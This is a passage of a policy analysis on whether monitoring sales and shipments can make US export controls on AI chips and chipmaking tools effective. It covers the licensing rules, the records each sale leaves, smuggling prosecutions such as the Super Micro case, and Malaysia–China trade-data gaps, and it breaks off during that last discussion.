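# Can monitoring sales and shipments make export controls on semiconductors and AI chips effective?

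## What the controls forbid and who watches the goods

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before selling certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They apply to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, away from China. Allies including Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of some chipmaking tools. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the same governments banned exports of a wide range of electronics to Russia, whose missiles and drones contain Western parts.

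The American rules on dual-use goods are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes them, decides on licenses and investigates violations. Goods still arrive where the rules forbid them, usually through a buyer in a third country whose order looked lawful at the time. The controls therefore depend on someone noticing the violation, such as an official reading export filings, a seller who doubts a customer, an inspector counting servers or a researcher comparing customs figures. How much they can notice depends on what the rules forbid and which records a sale leaves.

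### What triggers a license

A license requirement can attach to an item, a country, a buyer or a use, and often it takes two of these together.

BIS gives each controlled product a classification number on its Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them, including servers, under 4A090. The controls distinguish these chips from ordinary ones mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, have their own entries. A single rule in December 2024 added eight entries for such items and revised eight more, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

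Most products that fall under the EAR are not on the list, and companies can ship them to most of the world without a license. Russia is the big exception for chips. BIS requires a license to send it even the cheap, ordinary chips used in washing machines and cars, because Russian arms makers use them too. A chip may therefore need a license for Russia but not for Turkey, in which case the only violation is sending it on from Turkey to Russia without one.

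The most important destinations for AI chip controls are the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, and Hong Kong counts as China for this purpose. The chip rules add Macau.

Sales to some buyers require a license wherever the buyer is. BIS publishes an Entity List of organizations that may receive specified items only under license. For advanced chips, the location of a company's headquarters also matters, so selling to the Jakarta subsidiary of a Chinese company requires a license, just as selling to a company in Beijing does. BIS long applied the Entity List only to the organizations and addresses named on it, which left out legally separate subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to any company at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the extension within two months during trade talks with China. As of mid-2026,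 the extension was due to take effect again on November 10, 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Whether goods need a license can also depend on how they will be used. BIS requires one for some goods if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer or an advanced chip factory in China.

Some of these triggers are easier for an outsider to check than others. A customs officer can read the part number on an item and find the port in the shipping papers, but can't tell from the crate who owns the company that ordered the goods, much less how that company will later use them. The rules on AI chips have moved toward ownership and use, which are the hardest to determine from shipping records.

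### One server, step by step

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia wants a server with eight Nvidia chips in it.

Nvidia designs the chip, a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures the processor, and a packaging company joins it to its memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the customer checks that foundries and packagers must make. The risk at this stage is that a Chinese designer will order chips through a front company, which buys in its own name to hide the real customer. Foundries and packagers must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data center chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS keeps a list of approved designers. The vetting forms these firms complete and their reports to BIS are not public.

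The finished chips go to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, though some customers buy straight from Nvidia (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The sale produces a purchase order and a commercial invoice, which list the goods, the price and the parties. The buyer and seller keep these in their own files. BIS has the authority to review them, but it is unclear how systematically it does so.

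The builder may then sell to a distributor. The few large distributors, which include TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with the final customer. They sell to smaller resellers scattered around the world. Each resale produces a new invoice that the earlier sellers have no automatic right to see. A seller can, however, request an end-user statement from further down the chain, which is a signed declaration of who will finally possess the server and what they will do with it. BIS sees the statement when it accompanies a license application or when an investigator demands it. The statement can be unreliable because the person who signs it may be the one with the most reason to lie about the customer.

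If the server ships from the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must first file the details in the Automated Export System, a government database that returns a transaction number as proof. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can read these filings, which are not public. The system covers only departures from the United States, so it has no record of a server built in Taiwan and flown to Kuala Lumpur, even though the EAR cover the sale. Taiwanese and Malaysian customs hold the declarations for that shipment, and US officials have to ask for them.

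The carrier issues an air waybill, or a bill of lading for sea freight, that lists the contents and the names of the shipper and recipient. The shipper, the recipient, the carrier and customs officers at either end can see it. Much cargo is transshipped through an intermediate port, often lawfully. But if someone resells the server at the stopover, the next leg has a new waybill with new names, and only someone who has both documents can connect the two legs.

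Data center staff log what they receive. This inventory log would be the most useful record for checking that the server is still there, but the EAR's general recordkeeping rules do not cover it. As an exception, "Data Center Validated End Users", operators that BIS has approved in advance, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. For all other operators, BIS has license applications and export filings, which show cumulative totals of what was shipped but not what remains in the data center.

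Every step leaves a record, but nobody holds all of them. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness because smugglers can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures. They propose tracing a random sample of chips through the whole chain, from manufacturer to final facility, but expect this alone to work only against actors of low to moderate sophistication. They think its most practical use would be to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to banned customers. That use would not cover sales through resellers, where the final buyer is hardest to identify.

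### US law abroad, and what a seller must know

Diversion means sending a controlled item to a buyer, place or use that the rules or its license forbid. Much of it happens between two foreign companies abroad, so controls that stopped at the American border would achieve little. The EAR cover American goods anywhere in the world, as well as foreign goods that contain more than a small share of controlled American content. They also cover certain foreign goods that are the "direct product" of American technology or software, or that come from a plant that is itself such a product.

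The last ground matters most for advanced chips. Foundries in Taiwan and South Korea depend on American design software and machines, so US law can apply to a chip that has never entered the United States. Sending that chip from Malaysia to China is a re-export, which means a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and it needs a license just as a shipment from California would. A sale between two companies inside Malaysia can also need one.

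BIS has enforced this reach against large companies. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over equipment it had assembled and tested in South Korea. It had moved that work after BIS put a customer on the Entity List. Its compliance staff reasoned that the machines had become foreign goods, but BIS disagreed. The penalty was twice the value of the sales, the most the statute allows. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software produced in Germany for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. According to Miller & Chevalier, the controls applied because the plants contained equipment that counted as the direct product of American technology.

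Both firms have a great deal to lose in the United States, while a small reseller in Southeast Asia may have nothing there. Such resellers are still liable under the EAR, and BIS can impose civil penalties on them on its own, but an arrest requires an indictment by the Justice Department and usually an extradition. Avellar and Grunewald add that tracking chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires access to company records and perhaps site visits.

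Original sellers such as Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does with their products only if they had "knowledge" that it intended to divert them. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids the facts. A red flag is a feature of a sale that obliges the seller to ask further questions before shipping, such as an order for hundreds of servers from a company with no computing business. BIS's guidance also forbids sellers to "self-blind" by preventing relevant information from reaching them.

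BIS alleged that Cadence Design Systems, an American supplier of chip design software, had "reason to know" that a Chinese customer was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Cadence's lawyers eventually spotted the red flags and moved to drop the customer, but the company kept exporting to an associated organization. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty and admitted to conduct that included 61 violations of the EAR. The case cost it a combined $140 million.

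A seller who asks sensible questions and receives convincing false answers has still generally met the legal standard. And the more resellers stand between Nvidia and the data center, the fewer red flags Nvidia sees.

### The rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first controls of the current kind on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking items, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS revised and strengthened them in October 2023. Their stated purpose was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make the kinds BIS considered critical for military advantage.

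In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into three tiers with different licensing terms. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The rule stayed on the books for well over a year, but BIS never enforced it. Older requirements, including the one for companies headquartered in China, remained in force.

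The next large change loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for training and running AI models, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal alert on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the corresponding rule. From January 15, 2026, the bureau would review license applications for these sales case by case instead of under a presumption of denial.

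The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as is the case for the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States for domestic use. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers so that it does not rent the chips to banned organizations, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The bureau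 expected about 100 more license applications a year.

The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Re-exports of the same chip from a third country still face a presumption of denial. An H200 in Shenzhen is therefore no longer evidence of a violation by itself. An observer would also need to know the chip's route, which means matching its serial number to a license.

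Few licensed chips moved at first. China also requires import licenses, and the first H200s reached the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products of the H200's generation to China in the three months to October 25, 2026. In mid-November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it was no longer shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The licensing policy itself has not changed.

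The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), tightened the controls again when it took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS takes public comments until January 19, 2027. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The rule also covers data centers anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, gives foundries fewer ways around the presumption about advanced chips, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

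Before November, BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for the Malaysian server if the buyer had no Chinese parent and no other restriction applied, so it had no application to review. Now officials get the name of the end user before the server ships. They can still believe a false name, but they have a chance to question it.

The exemption is wide, however. No license is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the transaction is reported. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must report it, so the buyer does not report on itself. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. BIS receives these reports instead of deciding beforehand whether to allow each sale.

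Smugglers may also turn to a country that isn't among the five listed. BIS can add countries to the list, and in the rule it also threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower standing in the export control system. It threatens to put the firms involved on the Entity List. Whether Washington would use such measures against a friendly government is unclear.

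### What would count as success

People who disagree about whether export controls work often judge them by different standards, so the same evidence can look very bad by one standard and encouraging by another.

The strictest standard is stopping all leakage. It makes sense where a single unit does lasting harm, which might be true of an advanced chipmaking machine because it can produce chips for years. AI chips, by contrast, matter in quantities of thousands. Probably no customs system could stop every smuggled chip, and one proven case is enough to fail this standard.

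Smuggling would help China's AI companies a great deal if it matched their lawful supply, but a few dozen servers would make little difference. Because smuggled chips come in several models, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The total is hard to measure because it includes chips that nobody caught, which have to be estimated. Smuggling can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to monitoring. While Nvidia was selling billions of dollars' worth of licensed chips to China, buyers there presumably had less reason to smuggle, and they may have had more after Nvidia halted those sales in November.

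The easiest standard for controls to meet is making leakage slow and expensive. Avellar and Grunewald rely on it when they argue that a check smugglers can evade can still be worth having if evading it raises their costs. Evidence that controls meet this standard would be higher prices in China than elsewhere, long waits and orders that never arrive. But controls can meet it and still let many chips through if the buyers are rich and patient. A premium of a few percent would do little to deter a well-funded AI company. The added cost matters to the extent that it leaves the buyer with fewer chips or delays their arrival.

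Under all three standards, it matters when a diversion is discovered. Interception stops the goods before they arrive. Later detection can lead to fines, prison terms and new names on the Entity List, which may deter other smugglers, but it seldom brings the chips back. A server that appears in an indictment two years after it shipped may have been running for most of that time.

Opportunities for interception are also limited. If the Malaysian company receives its server lawfully and resells it to China a month later, the first shipment violates no controls unless the company already planned the resale, so an American customs officer has no violation to stop. The opportunity comes at the second shipment, in Malaysia, where BIS has the fewest records. Most public evidence about smuggling comes from prosecutions, and so from violations detected after shipment. Prosecutions increase both when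 investigators improve and when smuggling grows, so the cause of an increase can't be determined from the count alone.

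## Court cases: how controlled goods reached China and how the schemes were found

Investigators can get records that other outsiders cannot, such as private messages, bank transfers, warehouse video and the purchase orders of several companies in the same chain. When they bring a case, some of this evidence becomes public. How reliable it is depends on the stage of the case. An indictment is an accusation that a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecution's side. A guilty plea is one person's admission and doesn't prove the charges against anyone else. A settlement usually ends a dispute before a judge has examined the facts. The largest AI chip case so far has produced two indictments and one guilty plea but has not yet gone to trial.

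### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer is a California company that builds Nvidia chips into AI servers. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with conspiring to send its servers to China without a license. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

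The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user so that Super Micro would approve the orders.

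The first leg of this route ran between two sites of the same manufacturer, and the second was a delivery to a paying customer outside China. If the allegations are true, both were illegal because the people arranging them already knew where the servers would end up, but the paperwork would not have shown that. Only the third leg was a visible violation, and the US export filing system did not cover it because it started in a foreign country.

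Company-1 bought roughly $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro between 2024 and 2025, and news reports often describe that whole amount as smuggled. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* adds that these included machines with Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips. The March announcement gives no total for the whole period, but it calls the quantities "massive", and the replica servers described below suggest that a large part of the rest also went to China.

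The $510 million of servers allegedly shipped in those few weeks would have held on the order of 10,000 chips, enough to matter to a Chinese AI company. Many of the earlier cases involved a few hundred. This rough estimate is based on another case, discussed below, in which would-be smugglers ordered 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 2,250 servers, which usually hold eight chips each. The true number of servers was probably lower, because B200 servers cost more than the older ones in that order.

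Members of Super Micro's compliance team raised concerns about suspicious purchases. Liaw allegedly pressed them to "speed up their compliance review", according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. Customer checks are generally designed to catch lies by the customer. If prosecutors are right, one of the most senior people at the seller was helping the customer lie, and he had the standing to hurry the staff doing the checks.

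Super Micro has blamed "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process. This fits the prosecutors' account that the defendants deceived the compliance team, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have noticed sooner. In 2006 Super Micro settled a case over exports to Iran, and the sentencing memo called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes". Fortune (2026) found that the alleged scheme worked in a similar way to the earlier one, and noted that the company had set up an export control program before officials brought charges in the earlier case.

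### The replica servers

Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025 to check whether the servers it had sold were where they should be. Prosecutors say the real servers were already in China by then. The defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas.

Some of the same replicas were used again for a Commerce Department inspection. Before the inspectors arrived, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked them in a rented warehouse, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. The Justice Department calls this "an attempt to pass an inspection" and does not say whether it worked.

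The replicas were meant to fool an inspector who counts boxes and compares serial numbers with a list. That check confirms only that the right labels are in the building. Opening some of the machines and switching them on would have exposed a replica at once. A warehouse full of boxed servers was arguably a simpler warning sign. AI servers lose value quickly, and a cloud company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them would normally want them running in a data center, so finding them in storage ought to prompt questions even if every label matches.

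The staging took some effort but probably cost little compared with the value of the servers. Even a perfect audit could not have stopped the largest known shipments, which took place about three months earlier. But it might have led Super Micro to cut off Company-1, and might have brought the criminal case forward.

### The new defendant and Megaspeed

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. It also alleges that the defendants diverted some of the servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company.

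Shao is a Chinese businessman who owns several companies, including one that develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China and used his companies as fronts to hide who the orders were for. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that the customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

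The new allegations describe what happened after a customer check succeeded. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks and so was not a customer. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia-equipped servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote in a text that the real buyer was Megaspeed. According to Inquisitr, the hold stopped sales to the named company, as intended. It could not stop the same buyer from ordering under another company's name, particularly with help from someone who knew why Megaspeed had failed the checks.

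Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June 2025, about four months after Super Micro's hold. In July, Liaw allegedly texted Shao that Super Micro was starting to accept orders for a new allocation of Nvidia servers and asked him to "quickly order 256 servers". Each company kept its own list, and it's unclear whether either told the other why it had stopped dealing with Megaspeed.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, before either company began refusing to do business with it. In October 2025 *The New York Times* published an article asking whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips through Megaspeed. According to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026), the December 2026 indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. The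 indictment came at least 23 months after the investigation began, and prosecutors still have not charged Megaspeed itself. The company says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal investigation.

Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of taking part. A week before the new indictment, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. He also testified that diversion is hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happens with a "customer's customer's customer". That is often true, but in this case the alleged organizer sat on the board of Super Micro, which was Nvidia's own customer. Nvidia has since delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export control violations, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert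 Nvidia technology* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

Sun is the only one of the four men whose guilt is established. He pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to three counts of conspiracy and one of obstructing justice (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defense. Chang and Shao are fugitives, and US officials believe Shao is in China, where an American court can't reach him.

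### Smaller schemes and a chipmaking-tool case

Most other prosecutions concern smaller quantities, and they use simpler versions of the same method.

In the Janford case, prosecutors allege that Hon Ning "Mathew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li set up a fake real estate company in Tampa, Florida, as a front for exporting Nvidia chips through Malaysia and Thailand. According to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 400 A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 dates from 2020 and was far from Nvidia's best chip by then. Law enforcement disrupted two further attempts to export better hardware, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips and the other involving 50 separate H200 chips. The government is seeking to keep the H200s. MCAC's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for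 Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Maryland state agency's copy of the federal announcement, lists four defendants, all of whom lived in the United States.

Investigators missed the first shipments or could not act in time, but they stopped the later ones. Detecting a smuggling group late can therefore still lead to interception if the group keeps shipping and investigators are watching by then. This is probably the most realistic way for American officials to seize chips before they leave the country.

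In a larger case, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork about what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million of the money came from China. As with Super Micro, the amount certain to have arrived is smaller than the total, because the $160 million includes failed attempts. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers at American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. BIS might license the H200s today, but shipping them without a license remains illegal.

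In August 2025, prosecutors charged the two people behind ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California. They allege that the company exported Nvidia chips to China without licenses from October 2022, when the controls began, until July 2025. Its export records listed freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia as recipients, but the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Neither record is strong evidence on its own, since freight forwarders routinely receive goods for other people, but anyone who compared the two would have had good reason to ask who the customer was.

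A case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English shows a seller's checks working. Kelly allegedly started a group chat called "GPU Partnership" in May 2023 to organize purchases of Nvidia servers for Chinese buyers. That October, English placed a $170 million order for 750 servers, 600 of which contained chips that needed a license for export to China. The group allegedly forged end-user certificates and presented buyers in Thailand as the customers. One company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* identifies the intended supplier only as a California computer hardware company.

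The group kept trying after the refusals. In March 2024, five months after the first order, Kelly allegedly drafted a message seeking new partners, and Zheng told him to delete every reference to China because it would "draw attention from US government". Gerut reports that the arrests came only in March 2026. The seller's check prevented a very large diversion, which is more than most of the monitoring in these cases achieved, but the group remained free to look for a less careful seller for more than two years.

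In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men under fraud law rather than export controls, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The transactions were worth about $390 million. Officials said that the servers came from Dell and Super Micro and went on to Malaysia, but that it was uncertain whether Malaysia was the final destination. The inquiry began with an anonymous tip. Singapore does not enforce America's unilateral export controls, but lying to a supplier is a crime under its own law, so its police could make arrests without an extradition request and without first proving that anything had reached China. The charges are therefore weaker evidence of where the servers ended up than export-control charges would be.

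Applied Materials shipped about $126 million of chipmaking equipment through its South Korean subsidiary to SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, mostly in 2021 and 2022. BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. Nobody disguised their identity in these sales. As described earlier, the dispute was over whether machines assembled in Korea still needed an American license. In 2022, Applied Materials received a subpoena about shipments to Chinese customers, so investigators could find the customer's name in its sales records. Reaching a settlement still took more than three years. Late detection was especially harmful because the penalty does not remove the machines.

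The table gives the sums stated by prosecutors or regulators. Each delay runs from the shipments, or from the first order if nothing shipped, to the first charge, plea or settlement.

| Case | Goods and value | Route | Dates and delay | Warning sign on the public record | Charges and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Nvidia servers; $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted in spring 2025 | US, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | 2024–2025; about 10 months for the spring 2025 shipments | Compliance staff questioned purchases | One guilty plea; one not-guilty plea, trial due March 2027; two fugitives |
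| Janford | 400 A100 chips | US, Malaysia and Thailand, China | October 2024–January 2025; 10 to 13 months | A real estate company buying AI chips | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Hao Global | H100 and H200 chips; at least $160 million, including attempts | From the US with false paperwork | October 2024–May 2025; 5 to 12 months | Over $50 million in payments from China | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
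| ALX Solutions | Nvidia chips; tens of millions of dollars | US, Singapore and Malaysia, China | October 2022–July 2025; 1 to 34 months | Payers did not match listed recipients | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | 750 servers ordered for $170 million, then 500 more; both orders failed | Planned through Thailand | October 2023 onward; 29 months | Seller's compliance controls | Three people charged, March 2026 |
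| Singapore fraud case | Dell and Super Micro servers; about $390 million | Singapore, Malaysia, then uncertain | 2023–2024; up to about two years | Anonymous tip | Three people charged, February 2025 |
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking equipment; about $126 million | US, South Korea, China | Mostly 2021–2022; roughly four to five years | Customer was on the Entity List | Civil settlement of about $252 million, February 2026 |

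### Why the delays look shorter than they are

When AI chips did ship, the first charge often came about a year after a shipment. David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles such investigations, told Gerut that most take years to develop, and that cases now under investigation probably won't produce charges for several more years. The chip controls date only from October 2022, so any case that takes five years to build can't have appeared yet. The public cases are therefore the fast ones, and the average delay will probably rise as slower investigations finish. The Applied Materials settlement, which concerned earlier shipments, may be a better guide to how long a complicated case takes.

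Charges also come after officials discover a scheme, so the delay in the table is an upper limit on how long they took to notice it. In the Janford case, officials were disrupting shipments before they announced any arrests. Prosecutors sometimes wait so that they can identify more of the people involved, and in the Hao Global case the guilty pleas stayed sealed for about two months. Outsiders can't work out the actual delay because the authorities seldom disclose what first caught their attention. Investigators may have found some of the warning signs in the table only after something else had led them to the case.

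Even so, a buyer who gets Nvidia's current AI chip and keeps it for a year has used it for much of the time when it is most valuable, because Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every one to two years.

More investigators should shorten the wait somewhat. Congress gave BIS an additional $44 million to combat illicit technology exports. For fiscal 2027 the administration has requested $450 million and a staff of 1,077, about twice the number who work on export controls now, according to Gerut.

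### What the cases leave out

Court files are most useful as evidence of smugglers' methods and intent. They can include texts in which an executive writes that the real buyer isn't the Southeast Asian company named in customs records. The messages also show which checks the smugglers worried about. Zheng's group allegedly worked on ways to persuade compliance teams that the buyers were Thai, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly used encrypted messages to hide their scheme from the company's compliance staff. They probably wouldn't have done this if they had expected nobody to look. This is decent evidence that checks make smuggling harder, but it gives little indication of how much harder.

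The files are much weaker evidence of how typical these schemes are. Every American smuggling prosecution described here involved a person or company based in the United States, which gave investigators someone to subpoena or arrest. A Malaysian reseller that buys Taiwanese-built servers and sells them to a Chinese company may break the same American rules without involving anyone American prosecutors can reach. Such schemes could be common and still almost never appear in an American court. The defendants were also careless about what they wrote down. In a message that is now evidence, Zheng assured Kelly that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". Smugglers who keep such conversations off their phones are presumably harder to convict, and the cases can't show how many there are.

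Fines are also a poor guide to how much was smuggled. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology smuggled to China. Most of that came from Applied Materials and Cadence, large American companies that keep records and can pay. A front company with a rented office may have shipped more chips, but the government can collect little from it.

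Court files also usually don't identify the people who wanted the chips. Prosecutors refer to "Company-1", "Broker-1" and unnamed customers, partly because American prosecutors generally avoid naming people and companies that have not been charged. The public can trace a server to China but often not to the data center where it runs, and so usually can't learn whether the buyer was training a leading AI model, serving a military laboratory or renting out computing power.

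Adding up the cases gives an unstable total, because one scheme can be larger than all the others combined. In February 2026, the Janford, Hao Global, ALX and Singapore cases added up to about $600 million, including some failed attempts and some servers whose destination was uncertain. A month later, the Super Micro indictment described purchases worth four times as much. Most of those purchases, and the $510 million of shipments, had already happened when the smaller cases were in the news.

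## Trade data: customs totals, shipment records and company ownership

Customs data also cover the foreign resellers who rarely appear in American court files. Governments publish the monthly value of trade between two countries in broad categories of goods. Commercial databases also include some countries' records of individual shipments, often with the names of the exporter and the buyer. Neither source shows intent, so researchers have to infer smuggling from discrepancies in the figures, after ruling out lawful explanations.

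### China's imports and Malaysia's exports

Mirror statistics are two countries' records of the same trade. If a Malaysian company exports a server to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import of about the same value. Researchers compare the totals because a smuggler who hides goods from one customs service may have no reason to hide them from the other.

The totals rarely match exactly, but the difference can be small. US and Chinese figures for China's exports to the United States differed by 1.3% in total from 2018 through 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, though that average hides a break in the longer pattern.

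The gap for servers between Malaysia and China is far larger. Juniewicz compared the two countries' records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published for the research group Epoch AI in September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole gap of about $3.2 billion consisted of eight-chip servers at about $227,000 each, the price in the failed order by Zheng's group, it would amount to roughly 14,000 servers and 110,000 chips.

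Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction because the exporter in Malaysia has to deceive someone, while the Chinese importer may not need to. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out, so a buyer there can truthfully declare a server to customs.

Malaysian officials have caught exporters making the matching false declaration. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport, worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million), that the exporter had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another case that October, in which servers were falsely declared as electric components. If either shipment had left, Malaysia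 would have recorded it under the wrong category in its trade statistics. Both seizures came after the period Juniewicz examined, so they show that smugglers use this method, but not how often they used it in 2024 and 2025.

### Innocent explanations for the gap

Export values usually leave out international freight and insurance, while import values usually include them. This difference can't explain much here. Even if freight and insurance added 10%, a high estimate for machines that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would rise only to $0.66 billion.

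Shipping time explains little of the gap either. A server that left Malaysia in late December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 would appear only in China's total for the two years. But to account for the gap, about $3 billion of servers would have had to be in transit at the start of 2024. The journey takes only days or weeks, and $3 billion is five times the value of the servers Malaysia recorded exporting to China over the next two years.

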